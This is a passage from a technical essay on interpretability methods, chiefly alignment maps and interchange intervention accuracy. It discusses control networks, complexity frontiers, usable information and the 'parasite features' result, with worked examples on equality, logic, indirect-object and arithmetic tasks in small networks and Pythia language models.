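Such failures are common enough to matter. For indirect object identification, Sutter and colleagues trained each map on two passes through a million interventions in batches of 256, or about 7,800 steps. On the smallest language model with random weights, the loss stayed flat from about step 4,000 to step 6,000 and then fell suddenly. If they had stopped at step 6,000, they would have recorded a failure where the full run succeeds. The two smallest models also needed higher numerical precision and a learning rate ten times larger for the search to converge. Each point on the curve is therefore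 a lower bound on the accuracy its map class can reach, for both the control network and the trained one.

### Reading the curve

The height of the curve at a given complexity is the usual IIA, and it needs a baseline. Swapping nothing already scores 50% on the equality task, so a score of 62% would be only 12 points above that baseline. A second baseline is the network's accuracy without interventions, which Sutter and colleagues report alongside IIA. If the network gives the required answer more often after a swap than it gives the correct answer without one, the map is probably performing part of the computation.

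One can also fix an accuracy $\alpha$ and ask how complex a map must be to reach it:

$$c_\alpha = \min\{\,c : F(c) \ge \alpha\,\}.$$

In the invented table, the trained network reaches 90% with four layers and the control network needs eight.

Both readings depend on the data, the optimiser and the layer, so they are hard to interpret without the control curve. The vertical gap, $F_{\text{trained}}(c) - F_{\text{control}}(c)$, is 20 points with a one-layer map and one point with an eight-layer map. It must close as the map becomes more complex if both networks approach 100% accuracy. The horizontal gap compares the map complexity each network needs to reach the same accuracy. It does not vanish in this way and is often the better summary.

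### The equality network

Sutter and colleagues vary the map class on several networks and include controls, though they do not call their plots frontiers. Their equality network has three layers and gets more than 99% of inputs right. For each algorithm and layer, they trained maps from ten random seeds and report the best and mean accuracy.

Accuracy was generally lowest when the units were single neurons. With rotations, the network matched the two sensible algorithms, which store one or both equalities, much better in the first two layers than in the third. With a ten-layer RevNet, the best accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. An analyst using rotations would therefore have concluded that the equalities are easiest to find early in the network, which the RevNet results give no reason to believe.

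It turns out that no rotation could have done well at the third layer. As Sutter and colleagues define the network, only a linear readout comes after that layer. Suppose the network outputs True when $r \cdot h$ is above zero, up to a constant. After a swap with a linear map, the readout gives

$$r \cdot h' = \underbrace{r \cdot (I-P)\,h_b}_{\alpha(b)} \;+\; \underbrace{r \cdot P\,h_s}_{\beta(s)},$$

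a number that depends only on the base plus a number that depends only on the source. The left-equality algorithm requires True when the source's left equality agrees with the base's right equality. Take one base whose right pair matches ($b_1$) and one whose right pair does not ($b_0$), and choose sources $s_1$ and $s_0$ in the same way by their left pairs. Then $\alpha(b_1)+\beta(s_1)$ and $\alpha(b_0)+\beta(s_0)$ should be positive, while $\alpha(b_1)+\beta(s_0)$ and $\alpha(b_0)+\beta(s_1)$ should be negative. But the first two sums and the last two add up to the same total, so at most three of the four can have the right sign. On balanced inputs, no linear map of any intervention size can exceed 75%.

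A RevNet is not subject to this limit, because its inverse can compare the two equalities before the readout receives the result. So the perfect score at the third layer partly reflects a comparison that the map carries out. The match still has some value. If a layer holds the left equality and the final answer, the right equality can still be recovered, because the right pair matches exactly when the left equality and the answer agree. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* discusses a circuit built this way and accepts it, in a minimal sense, as an implementation of the algorithm that computes both equalities and then compares them. The paper concedes that many people would deny this and that the description may not explain much.

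The distances between activations suggest that the trained network is moving towards such a state. At the first layer, the closest inputs with different answers are 0.024 apart on average over ten samples, and the closest inputs that differ on at least one equality are 0.011 apart. At the third layer, these distances are 0.089 and 0.015. The closest inputs that differ on an equality must mostly share an answer, for instance because both pairs of objects match in one input and neither matches in the other. The network has moved inputs with different answers well apart, but has done little to separate inputs that reach the same answer in different ways.

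The control result comes from the first layer, with eight coordinates for each variable. The most complex maps reached more than 80% accuracy in the best of five runs even when the network's weights were still random. The network had not yet learned anything, so most of the advantage over guessing came from the map and from whatever a random layer preserves of its input. Simpler maps gradually caught up as the network trained. A near-perfect RevNet score is therefore much weaker evidence about what the network has learned, but the matches that simple maps find after training still have some support.

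### An algorithm that no map class matched

The third algorithm, which copies the first object, stayed near 50% with single neurons, with rotations and with ten-layer RevNets. If base and source are independent draws, 50% is the score one gets by swapping nothing. The objects are vectors of real numbers, so the source's first object will practically never equal the base's second object, and after the swap the algorithm treats the left pair as different. Half of the bases already have a left pair that differs, and for those the network gives the required answer without any intervention.

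Sutter and colleagues attribute the failure to the limited capacity of their RevNet, and the earlier experiment, in which the same kind of map fitted 1,000 interventions, supports this explanation. They also found some alignment with this algorithm in the first half of the network's training, mainly at the third layer, but this faded in the second half. A larger RevNet might fit the fully trained network too. The flat curve shows that matching this algorithm takes a complex map, but not that it takes one more complex than we could reasonably allow. The failure therefore doesn't establish that the frontier is working as it should, even though it is hard to believe that the network keeps a copy of the first object for later use.

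This failure seems to be behind a remark in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that the interventions guaranteed by the theorem "could not even be learned" with multi-layered reversible networks. The remark fits the first-object algorithm, but it is too strong as a summary of the experiments, because RevNets did learn maps for the two equality algorithms and for the language models below, including models with random weights. These maps worked on held-out interventions, so they were not simply the lookup tables used in the proof. The remark is more defensible if it concerns only those lookup tables, which nobody has learned on a large dataset. Even then, the difficulty of learning a lookup table gives little protection against spurious matches if gradient descent can find other maps that produce them.

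### Two algorithms for the same task

A control network tests whether a match depends on training. To test whether a match picks out the right algorithm, one can keep the network and try a rival algorithm instead. Sutter and colleagues did this with a task based on the distributive law of logic. The input is six objects in three pairs. Writing $p$, $q$ and $r$ for whether the first, second and third pairs match, the answer is

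$$(p \wedge q) \vee (q \wedge r) \;=\; q \wedge (p \vee r).$$

One algorithm, And-Or-And, follows the left side and stores $p \wedge q$ and $q \wedge r$. The other, And-Or, follows the right side and stores $q$ and $p \vee r$. Both always give the same answer, so distinguishing them requires interventions.

In the most useful version of the experiment, the researchers trained each network to use a known algorithm, either And-Or-And or And-Or. They assigned each of the algorithm's variables 12 of the 24 neurons in the second layer, and trained the network's weights so that swapping those neurons' values gave the outputs the algorithm requires. They then froze the network and searched for maps to both algorithms. At the second layer, maps using single neurons or rotations reached 100% accuracy for the algorithm the network was trained to use. For the other algorithm, they reached about 75%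 in the And-Or-And network and about 65% in the And-Or network. Maps using RevNets reached close to 100% for both algorithms.

The maps at the simple end of the curve identified the right algorithm, but those at the complex end did not. This is evidence for preferring simple maps, but it comes from a case that favours them, because training put each variable in its own neurons. Simple maps might not identify the right algorithm in a network that stores its variables nonlinearly.

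The results are less clear for networks trained on the task without such guidance. With rotations, And-Or scored higher, especially in later layers, where And-Or-And fell to nearly 50%. The 75% limit from the equality task doesn't explain that fall, because a linear readout can compute both "and" and "or". But a one-layer RevNet with a hidden size of only 4 matched And-Or-And almost perfectly, while And-Or never got a perfect score in the second layer at any hidden size tested. Which algorithm looks better therefore depends on how complex a map the analyst allows. Sutter and colleagues hypothesise that the network may first learn And-Or-And in a simple code and later turn it into a nonlinear one. In that case the RevNet results would point to the right algorithm and the rotation results to the wrong one, but the curves alone can't confirm this hypothesis.

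### Language models that cannot do the task

Sutter and colleagues studied indirect object identification in four Pythia language models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. They intervened at the middle layer and swapped half of the coordinates. Only the two larger models learned the task. RevNets nevertheless matched the algorithm perfectly in all four models when the weights were random, and reached high accuracy in the two smaller trained models, which can't reliably name the recipient.

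For the 410-million-parameter model, they also plotted the curve at successive points in training. The model starts to get the task right only at around step 3,000. An eight-layer RevNet was nearly perfect at every point, even before training began. A four-layer RevNet did almost as well, apart from a dip at step 1,000, when the model may be attending mostly to word frequency and ignoring context. RevNets of one and two layers reached perfect accuracy only later in training. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model's task accuracy did.

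This example makes the clearest case for plotting the frontier. With an eight-layer map, the trained and random models reach the same accuracy, so a single score at that depth would be almost uninformative. But the trained model needs only a one-layer map, and a linear map is nearly enough, whereas the random model needs at least four layers. Training has made the pattern of names easier to find and manipulate.

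It is harder to say whether the model stores the pattern linearly. Sutter and colleagues admit that they lean towards the linear representation hypothesis because linear accuracy follows task accuracy, but they can't support that intuition with an argument. They also point out that linear maps sometimes score higher than the model's own task accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map can help solve the task.

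The small models make the controls harder to interpret. RevNets matched the 31- and 70-million-parameter models less well after full training than at random initialisation, so the gap to the control is negative. The researchers tentatively suggest that small models saturate late in training, when their activations concentrate in a few directions and the map can't easily extract the relevant information. If so, random weights are not a neutral baseline, because a random layer may spread its inputs out more evenly than a trained one and so make that information easier to extract.

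Results were broadly similar across five training seeds of the 410-million-parameter model, with two exceptions. One model never learned the task. Another learned it, but the researchers found no good match even with complex maps, and they suspect their search missed one. It would therefore be premature to treat that low score as evidence that the model uses a different algorithm.

### What a control should change

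A control task changes less than randomising the weights, which removes everything a network has learned, including its ability to give sensible outputs. In *CausalGym*, a benchmark of linguistic tasks, Arora and colleagues adapted control tasks from probing to DAS. In one of their tasks, a language model must continue a sentence with "he" or "she" according to a name earlier in the sentence. The control version keeps the same sentences in the same two groups, but the correct continuations are two unrelated words, "dog" for one group and "give" for the other. They call the difference between DAS's scores on the original and control versions selectivity.

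The search can still use the source to identify which group a sentence belongs to, but it can no longer use any connection the model learned between the name and the pronoun. If the swap makes the model say "dog" as easily as "he", the map is controlling the output by itself. This test differs from giving each intervention its own random answer. The equality network has no such unrelated words, because it has only two outputs, which can only be relabelled by exchanging True and False.

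*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes making comparison with random networks a formal test. Its title refers to a well-known demonstration in neuroscience, in which a careless analysis of brain scans found apparent activity in a dead fish. The proposal is to apply the same interpretability method to the same architecture with randomised weights, and to ask whether the finding on the trained network could plausibly have come from randomised computation. For alignment maps, one could choose a statistic in advance, such as the IIA of the best two-layer RevNet, and compute it for the trained network and for $n$ random ones. A standard p-value is then

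$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{random networks that score at least as high as the trained one}\}}{n + 1}.$$

With five random networks, the p-value cannot fall below 1/6, however large the gap is. Reaching 0.05 takes 19 random networks, and each needs its own full search. Choosing the statistic in advance also matters, because an analyst who sees both curves first can nearly always find a complexity at which they differ.

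Passing this test would show that training made the match easier to find, but not that the network uses the algorithm. For example, a network trained to use And-Or compares the same objects that And-Or-And refers to, so a search for And-Or-And might well do better on it than on a random network. The test would then support an algorithm that the network does not run. *The Dead Salmons* itself calls the correction of such artefacts "a low bar". The paper also mentions random orthogonal transformations of a representation and partially trained checkpoints. A checkpoint from just before a model learns the task could match the trained model more closely than random weights do, since it already has much of the same geometry. But it may also have begun to compute the variable, which would make a small gap hard to interpret.

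### Why the curve supplies no cutoff

A frontier shows how much accuracy improves with each increase in complexity, but not how much complexity is too much, as Sutter and colleagues concede. A cutoff is hard to justify because there is no reason to expect that genuine codes always need simpler maps than spurious matches.

To see this, take a network that stores the left equality in a single neuron, with first half $f$ and second half $g$. Choose a twelve-layer RevNet $U$, and build a new network from

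$$\tilde f = U \circ f, \qquad \tilde g = g \circ U^{-1}.$$

The new network gives the same output on every input. It still computes and uses the left equality, because its second half begins by undoing $U$. But the obvious map that isolates the variable must now undo $U$ as well, and there may be no simpler one. If random networks start to match the algorithm at eight layers, any cutoff that excludes them would exclude this network too. Nobody would train such a network on purpose, but it shows that the plot puts two different things on one axis. The complexity of a genuine match depends on how the network encodes the variable, while that of a spurious match depends on how easily a map can tell inputs apart and reach the outputs it needs. Parasite features are the opposite case, since a cutoff loose enough to admit all linear maps would let them through.

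One response is to stop asking for a cutoff. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, even a contrived map gives real control over the network, because we can use it to work out how to intervene to get each output that the algorithm predicts. On this view, the network does implement the algorithm, and the remaining question is whether saying so explains anything. The position is consistent, but it doesn't help an analyst comparing the curves for And-Or and And-Or-And to decide which algorithm describes what the network does.

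A more practical response is to use control networks to set the limit. The analyst finds the complexity at which the search starts to succeed on these networks, and counts only matches that are clearly simpler. For the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, this would mean giving weight to the linear, one-layer and two-layer results, and very little to the eight-layer one. The limit would change with the layer, the intervention size and the amount of training data, all of which affect the control in much the same way. I think this is the best use of the frontier, and much better than reporting only the IIA of a powerful map.

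It works better for rejecting matches than for accepting them. Above the limit, a genuine code and a spurious match look the same, so the twelve-layer example would count as unproven however faithfully the network used its variable. Adding more random networks would not change this, because their curve is already near the top. The gap is also a difference between two lower bounds, so it is too large if the search does badly on the control and too small if the search does badly on the trained network. An analyst who tunes the search much more on the trained network than on the control can therefore produce a large gap even when there is no real difference.

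Finally, the result depends on the choice of control networks. Testing a random network shows what the map can do without any learned computation, but a more worrying comparison is with a trained network that solves the same task differently. The And-Or experiments had such networks because the researchers built them. For a language model that learned its task from ordinary text, researchers usually don't know of a copy that solves it differently. The height of the control curve also depends on how much the test inputs differ from the training inputs. In the main language-model experiments, the held-out pairs reused names from training, and the match on the random model failed when the names were new.

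## Asking what the network's later layers could read

A limit on complexity counts everything an alignment map does as the analyst's work, even when the network does the same work itself, as when it undoes $U$ in the twelve-layer example. An alternative is to say that a layer represents a variable, such as the left equality, only if the layers after it could extract that variable. *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training* (Kleinman, Achille and colleagues, 2020) takes this approach, defining information as usable if later layers, which consist of affine transformations and simple nonlinearities, can easily extract it.

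Ordinary information theory doesn't capture this distinction. Dubois, Kiela and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* that an invertible function leaves mutual information unchanged, so it can be as high for a tangled code as for a cleanly separated one. Every alignment map $\phi$ is invertible, so $I(\phi(h); v) = I(h; v)$ for any variable $v$. If different inputs always produce different activations, the activations determine every variable of every algorithm, even in a network with random weights.

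### Information relative to a reader

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make information depend on who is trying to use it. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be a reader class, a set of functions that take a value of $X$, or nothing at all ($\varnothing$), and return probabilities for $Y$. (The same letter stood for a map class earlier.) The usable information is

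$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X), \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\big].$$

The first term is the lowest expected log loss the class can achieve without seeing $X$, and the second is the lowest it can achieve after seeing $X$. For a layer, $X$ is the activations and $Y$ is the variable. The definition requires that any prediction the class can make without $X$, it can also make with $X$, so the result is never negative. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every function, the result is ordinary mutual information. If the class can predict any fixed distribution over $Y$, the first term is the entropy of $Y$, so enlarging the class can only increase the usable information.

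Xu and colleagues illustrate the definition with encryption. An encrypted message contains everything in the original text, but a reader with limited computing power can predict almost nothing from it. Decrypting the message creates usable information, although no computation can increase mutual information. An alignment map is also a computation, added by the analyst, and a powerful map can make an unreadable code readable. The network's later layers never receive $\phi(h)$, so a fair test has to give the reader the layer's own activations, $h$.

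### Reading one answer from two signs

Suppose a layer has two neurons that hold the two equalities of the hierarchical equality task. The first, $h_1$, is +1 if the left pair matches and −1 if it doesn't, and $h_2$ does the same for the right pair. All four states (±1, ±1) are equally likely. The variable to read is whether the signs differ, in which case the answer to the task is False. Assigning probability 1/2 to each value of this variable gives a cross-entropy loss of one bit.

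A linear reader gives "differ" the probability $\sigma(s)$, where $s = a h_1 + b h_2 + c$ and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The mean of $s$ is $c$ both over the two states whose signs differ and over the two whose signs agree. Because log loss is convex in $s$, the reader does at least as well if it ignores the activations by setting $a$ and $b$ to zero. Its best loss is therefore still one bit, and the usable information is $1 - 1 = 0$.

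Now allow the reader two rectified units, neurons that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Together they can compute

$$\max(0,\, h_1 + h_2) + \max(0,\, -h_1 - h_2) = |h_1 + h_2|,$$

which is 0 when the signs differ and 2 when they agree. Setting $s = k(1 - |h_1 + h_2|)$ gives a loss of $\log_2(1 + e^{-k})$ on every state. That is about 0.01 bits at $k = 5$ and approaches zero as $k$ grows, so the usable information is one bit. A reader with one rectified unit falls in between. It can separate a single state, such as (1, 1), from the other three, which is worth about 0.31 bits.

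This layer would therefore count as representing the answer under a rule that allows readers with a small hidden layer, but not under a rule that allows only linear readers. Allowing a small hidden layer admits some nonlinear codes but not all of them.

Requiring a linear reader is also different from requiring a linear alignment map. If the later layers compute $|h_1 + h_2|$, a rotation can make $h_1 + h_2$ a coordinate, and swapping it gives the right answer on every pair. With base (1, 1) and source (1, −1), the swap produces (0, 0), which the later layers classify as "differ". So a linear map succeeds even though a linear reader extracts no usable information. If the later layers instead check whether $|h_1 - h_2|$ is larger than $|h_1 + h_2|$, the same swap produces a tie, and a short calculation shows that no linear map that swaps one coordinate is right on all 16 pairs of base and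 source. The layer has the same activations, and therefore the same usable information, in both networks, but the right map depends on what the later layers compute.

### Giving the probe the form of the component

*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) bases the choice of reader class on the network's architecture. To estimate how much information a component could extract, it proposes training a probe with exactly the same form as the component. For a final linear layer, this means a linear probe. A linear probe is also the right reader for the third layer of the equality network, because only a linear readout follows that layer.

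Their main example is an attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between words. A head compares the activation vectors $r_i$ and $r_j$ of two words through a key matrix $K$ and a query matrix $Q$, and turns the results into weights:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big((K r_i) \cdot (Q r_j)\big)}{\sum_{j'} \exp\big((K r_i) \cdot (Q r_{j'})\big)}.$$

The variable is the sentence's syntax tree, which records how the words depend on each other. The probe gives each possible tree a probability proportional to the product of the weights on its edges. Pimentel and colleagues trained new matrices of the same size as the originals without changing the language model.

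An average English sentence carries an estimated 31.2 bits of information about its syntax tree. The probe extracted up to 28.0 bits (90%) from BERT, and up to 82% and 89% from the related models RoBERTa and ALBERT. It extracted far less from an untrained model with BERT's architecture. A narrow probe can therefore distinguish a trained network from a random one, which the eight-layer RevNet map could not do for indirect object identification. But a probe can also be too narrow to recover all the information it otherwise could. This one recovered at most 23 bits when it had to use the same matrix for $K$ and $Q$, a restriction that real attention heads don't have.

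Pimentel and colleagues then put the weights of BERT's own attention heads into the formula for trees. No head's weights strongly resembled a syntax tree. Each head might use part of the tree, but the experiment shows only that a head could read syntax from these activations. Pimentel and colleagues therefore call their measurement an upper bound on what the component extracts, and they don't know how loose it is.

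### Retrained and frozen readers

In a transformer, the analyst can choose among several later components to read a given layer's output. Retraining the chosen component's weights measures what a component of that form could extract, while keeping them frozen measures what this particular component makes available.

| Reader | With retrained weights | With frozen weights |
|---|---|---|
| An attention head's value projection | Linear functions of one word's activations | The linear features that the head can copy |
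| An attention head's key and query projections | Products of activations, within a word or between words | The comparisons that the head makes |
| The next MLP | Functions that one hidden layer can compute | The features in that MLP's hidden layer |
| All the remaining layers | Almost any function of the input | The network's output |

A head's value projection, which determines what the head copies from a word, is linear, so it gets none of the bit from the two signs. The next multilayer perceptron (MLP), the small feedforward network that usually follows attention, can get the full bit. The head's key and query projections are also linear, but together they can get the bit because the attention score multiplies their outputs. If $K$ picks out $h_1$ and $Q$ picks out $h_2$, a word's score against itself is $h_1 h_2$, which is 1 when the signs agree and −1 when they differ.

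Freezing the weights makes the test stricter. None of a frozen component's outputs is labelled "signs differ", so the analyst has to train a small readout on top of it. In effect, the frozen test is a linear probe one step further into the network. Suppose the next MLP has two hidden units, $\max(0, h_1)$ and $\max(0, h_2)$. On the four states these units only rescale and shift the original neurons, so a linear readout still gets zero bits, while a retrained MLP of the same size gets one bit. If the frozen units are instead $\max(0, h_1 + h_2)$ and $\max(0, -h_1 - h_2)$, the frozen and retrained MLPs both get one bit.

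That strictness can also exclude genuine codes. A network may extract a variable over several layers or split the extraction among heads. In the twelve-layer example, the first layer of $U^{-1}$ might reveal nothing about the left equality, although all twelve layers together recover it. Retraining that one layer probably wouldn't help. The test would need to include the whole inverse, which suggests using all the remaining layers as the reader.

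But if the analyst retrains a deep stack of layers, the test excludes almost nothing. In a deep transformer with random weights, the activations after the first layer almost surely still identify the input. Retraining all the later layers to predict a variable is the same as training a new network with a random first layer. Such a network could learn to compute the left equality, the first object or most other simple functions of the input. The test would then find the variable in a control network that had never computed it. This makes a retrained deep reader nearly as permissive as an unrestricted alignment map for deciding which variables a layer contains.

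Complex readers also pose a statistical problem. Pimentel and colleagues split a probe's loss into the uncertainty that no reader could remove, the extra loss from restricting the class of readers, the extra loss from imperfect training, and measurement error. For a reader resembling the whole of BERT, they expect the restriction to add little loss compared with imperfect training, so the score would mostly reflect how well the reader was trained. Xu and colleagues prove a related bound on the error in estimating usable information, and this bound grows with the complexity of the reader class.

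Freezing the entire stack doesn't solve this. If we look only at its final output, we learn the network's answer to the task but nothing about the left equality. Looking inside it requires choosing a layer and training a readout there, which brings back the choice of reader. It is probably most informative to compare retrained and frozen versions of the same small component. A large difference, like the one Pimentel and colleagues found for syntax, means the component could extract the variable, but there is little evidence that it does.

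### Readable but unused

A variable can be easy to read without mattering to the network. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, separate four properties an internal state may have: it carries information, the information is useful for the system's goals, the information is in a usable format, and the system uses it. For example, a rat's brain might encode the texture of a maze's walls in a form that is easy to decode, even though the texture doesn't help the rat find its way out.

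Baker and colleagues also argue that linear decoding is a poor proxy for a usable format. It is too strict if single neurons can compute nonlinear functions of their inputs, and too lenient if each neuron has only a few connections, since a neuron may then be unable to read a direction spread over the whole population. If any decoder is allowed, however complicated and specialised, one could say that the retina represents the identity of objects, since the rest of the visual system contains such a decoder. Even a state that passes a sensible test may have no effect on behaviour, or later parts of the system may use it in a way that doesn't match the analyst's interpretation.

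Kleinman and colleagues showed that information from earlier training can remain readable in a network. In their checkerboard task, a network receives the proportions of red and green squares and the colours of a left and a right target, and must choose the side whose target matches the dominant colour. Once it has worked out the direction, it no longer needs the colours. A small network trained from random weights had one bit of usable information about the direction in its last layer and almost none about the dominant colour. When the researchers first trained the network to report the colour and then trained it on direction, its later representations kept some of the old structure. A variable could therefore be readable in the last layer even though the network's current task doesn't require it there.

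Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, show how a decoder can find a variable that the network never computed. They studied small networks that estimate a quantity from noisy cues. To do this well, a network has to give more weight to more reliable cues, and earlier work had concluded that such networks represent a posterior, the full probability distribution of the quantity given the cues. But the cues determine the posterior, so a powerful decoder could also recover it from a "copycat" network that merely passes its inputs to its hidden layer. Kalburge and Lengyel use the term "readout fallacy" for the mistake of inferring that a network computes a variable because a decoder can recover it.

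To catch this, they added a second test that uses one probe to recover the posterior from the hidden layer and another to recover the raw inputs. If the hidden layer represents the posterior and little else, the first probe should succeed and the second should fail. In feedforward networks with 200 hidden neurons, the posterior was easy to recover, but the inputs were mostly easy to recover too, about as easy as in the copycat. Recurrent networks that tracked a changing quantity discarded more of their inputs, but less than the optimal method does. Kalburge and Lengyel conclude that these networks recode their inputs instead of forming the posterior.

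Requiring a whole layer to discard everything except one variable would be too strict for alignment maps, though. A layer can hold the left equality and much else, and an alignment map is only a claim that certain coordinates hold it. Kalburge and Lengyel's weaker standard allows the layer to keep other information as long as a linear readout can isolate the posterior.

For an alignment map, it makes more sense to test what the swap transfers. The analyst could keep the base fixed, take many sources with the same left equality, and test whether a reader can identify the source from the swapped activations $h'$. If it can, the swap has transferred more than the equality. The BERT map for entailment would probably fail this test, since its coordinates held both words. Dubois and colleagues similarly require that no function in the reader class can separate examples that share a label, but they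 train the representation to meet this requirement, whereas an alignment map is applied to the network's existing representation.

### Adding a reader to the search

Usable information does not by itself constrain an alignment map, because $I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to v)$ depends on the layer and the variable and is the same for every $\phi$. We can use it to rule out a variable that no plausible reader could extract, but not to choose between two maps for a readable variable.

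One way to make the constraint apply to the map is to check what the reader finds after a swap. The analyst would first train a reader $r$ from the chosen class to predict the variable on ordinary runs, then freeze it and search for a map that minimises

$$L_r(\phi) = L(\phi) - \lambda \sum_{(b,s)} \log r\big(a(x_s) \mid h'\big).$$

The first term is the usual loss on the network's output. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises swaps after which the reader doesn't recover the source's value of the variable. This penalty should discourage maps that steer the output directly without changing the variable in any form that the later layers could read.

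However, the penalty wouldn't stop an unrestricted map. For the base A,A,B,C and the source D,E,F,F, a lookup table could send the swapped coordinates close to the activations for D,E,B,C. Neither pair in that input matches, so the reader would correctly classify the left pair as different, and the network would output True, as the algorithm requires. This could happen even if the network never uses the left equality. It is therefore still necessary to limit the map class and to test whether the later layers use the variable.

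Searches of the literature from 2025 and 2026 found no study that trains alignment maps under a reader constraint, so the proposal is untested in this form. Sutter and colleagues define restricted abstractions, but these limit only the map. The nearest recent work found is *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), which defines representations through causal abstraction and requires them to be simple enough that their values can be identified from the network's outputs. This requirement restricts what counts as a representation but does not add a reader to the search for a map.

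The random Pythia models that an eight-layer RevNet matched perfectly would make a good first test of the reader constraint. If a reader the size of the next MLP can't distinguish ABAB from ABBA in those models, the constraint would reject a known spurious match. If it can, random layers preserve the pattern in a readable form, and a constraint of that size would give little protection against such matches.

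## Checking that the later layers use the variable

High intervention accuracy shows that an analyst can control a network's output by swapping certain coordinates, but not that those coordinates control the output in an ordinary run. The inverse of the alignment map can produce a state that leads to the right output through a route that never connects the variable to the output when the network runs normally. Measures of usable information do not detect this problem, because later layers may be able to read a variable without using it.

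### Making gender control the verb

An English verb agrees with its subject in number, so a competent language model writes "the key is" and "the keys are". The subject's gender affects later pronouns but not the verb. Suppose a layer stores gender and number in separate coordinates. The first is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one. The second controls the verb, which is plural when the coordinate is above +2 and singular when it is below −2. "The man" and "the woman" are both singular, and both have −3 in the second coordinate.

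Now take an algorithm that is plainly false of this model, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. The base is "the man", at (−1, −3), and the source is "the woman", at (+1, −3). For a linear map that reads along $w = (1, \tfrac13)$ and writes along $u = (0, 3)$, the swap gives

$$w \cdot (h_s - h_b) = 2, \qquad h' = (-1, -3) + 2\,(0, 3) = (-1, +3).$$

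The second coordinate is now above +2, so the model outputs "are", as the false algorithm predicts. The reverse swap moves "the woman" to (+1, −9), where the model outputs a singular verb, also as predicted.

Gender still has no effect on the verb in this model. If we moved the base to (+1, −3), where "the woman" lies, the verb would stay singular. The map changes the second coordinate when the genders differ but leaves the first at −1, so the model would go on to write "he".

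A rotation, which reads and writes along the same direction, can raise the second coordinate by at most half the difference in gender. That takes the base to −2, four short of the plural threshold. But the verb stays singular only if the gender values are close enough together. If they were −6 and +6, the same rotation would raise the second coordinate by 6, to +3, and the verb would become plural.

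### When a linear map can join two directions

Sutter and colleagues prove in *Parasite Features* that an invertible linear map can make such a connection under three conditions. They call the result a parasite feature.

1. There is a steering direction. The network gives one output when the activations along it exceed a threshold $\delta_{\text{steer}}$, and the other output when they are below $-\delta_{\text{steer}}$.
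2. There is a discriminative direction. Inputs with one value of the variable lie above $\delta_{\text{disc}}$ along it, and the others lie below $-\delta_{\text{disc}}$.
3. The two directions are not parallel, and the two groups of inputs are compact enough and far enough apart:

$$2\,\delta_{\text{disc}}\,\varepsilon_{\text{gap}} > \varepsilon_{\text{spread}}\,\big(\varepsilon_{\text{max}} + \delta_{\text{steer}}\big).$$

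Here $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$ is the smallest distance from any input's activations to the steering threshold, $\varepsilon_{\text{max}}$ is the furthest any input lies along the steering direction, and $\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}$ is the largest difference along the discriminative direction between two inputs in the same group.

The inequality makes a suitable amplification possible. The map multiplies a difference along the discriminative direction by a factor and adds the result along the steering direction. The factor must be large enough for a swap between groups to cross both thresholds, and small enough for a swap within a group to cross neither. In the gender example, a swap between genders must move the second coordinate by more than 5, and a swap within a gender must move it by less than 1. A factor of 3 meets both conditions, as long as subjects of the same gender differ by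 less than 1/3 along the first coordinate.

These conditions don't require the network to connect the two directions, which may even be at right angles. Sutter and colleagues prove a similar theorem for rotations, which can't amplify. This theorem requires $\delta_{\text{disc}} > \varepsilon_{\text{max}} + \delta_{\text{steer}}$, so in the example the genders would have to lie more than 5 from zero. It also limits how much inputs of the same group may vary.

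The proofs also assume that the network gives the algorithm's answer when base and source share a value. The gender example violates this assumption. If both subjects are feminine, the swap changes nothing and the verb stays singular, although the false algorithm requires a plural. The match is therefore imperfect, for the same reason that the theorem about unrestricted maps covers only networks that solve the task. Sutter and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiment by training the map to leave the output unchanged on same-gender pairs.

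### Parasites in trained language models

Sutter and colleagues used Pythia-1B, a language model that handles ordinary subject-verb agreement well. The sentences had singular subjects such as "the man" or "the woman", and the map had to make the subject's gender control whether the next verb was singular or plural. They trained the maps on 400 pairs and tested them on 50 others, intervening at the last token of the subject. Maps that combined a rotation with a linear map gave strong control over the verb across many layers. Rotations alone had a weaker but noticeable effect.

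The larger class's advantage over rotations varied with the model. The score measures, in log-odds, how far the swap shifted the model towards the required verb. In the best layer of Qwen2-1.5B, the larger class scored 2.83 and rotations scored 2.03, or shifts of about 17-fold and 8-fold. In GPT-2 Medium, the larger class scored 2.46 and rotations scored 2.53, so restricting the search to rotations would have given no protection in that model.

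Nobody would propose that gender controls verb number, so this parasite would not mislead anyone. The second experiment is more troubling because the algorithm is plausible. To add two-digit numbers, a model might add the ones digits, note whether they carry, and add the carry to the tens. MIB, a benchmark for interpretability methods, proposes this algorithm for Llama-3.1-8B, which gets over 99% of such sums right. If the base is 27 + 64, which carries, and the source is 18 + 11, which doesn't, replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not align the carry variable with the model. Adding the small linear step made the swap work with high accuracy, and an analyst might well have concluded that the carry variable was real and rotations had been too weak to find it.

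To check this, Sutter and colleagues kept the same sums but trained maps to make the carry add or subtract $n$ instead of 10, for each $n$ from 1 to 9. Every map reached at least 96.6% accuracy. No sensible method of addition adds 7 when the ones digits carry, so we would expect the high score for 10 whether or not the model uses a carry variable there. These results don't rule out such a variable, because a model that used one would still have separate directions for shifting its answers, and a map could join the carry to those directions.

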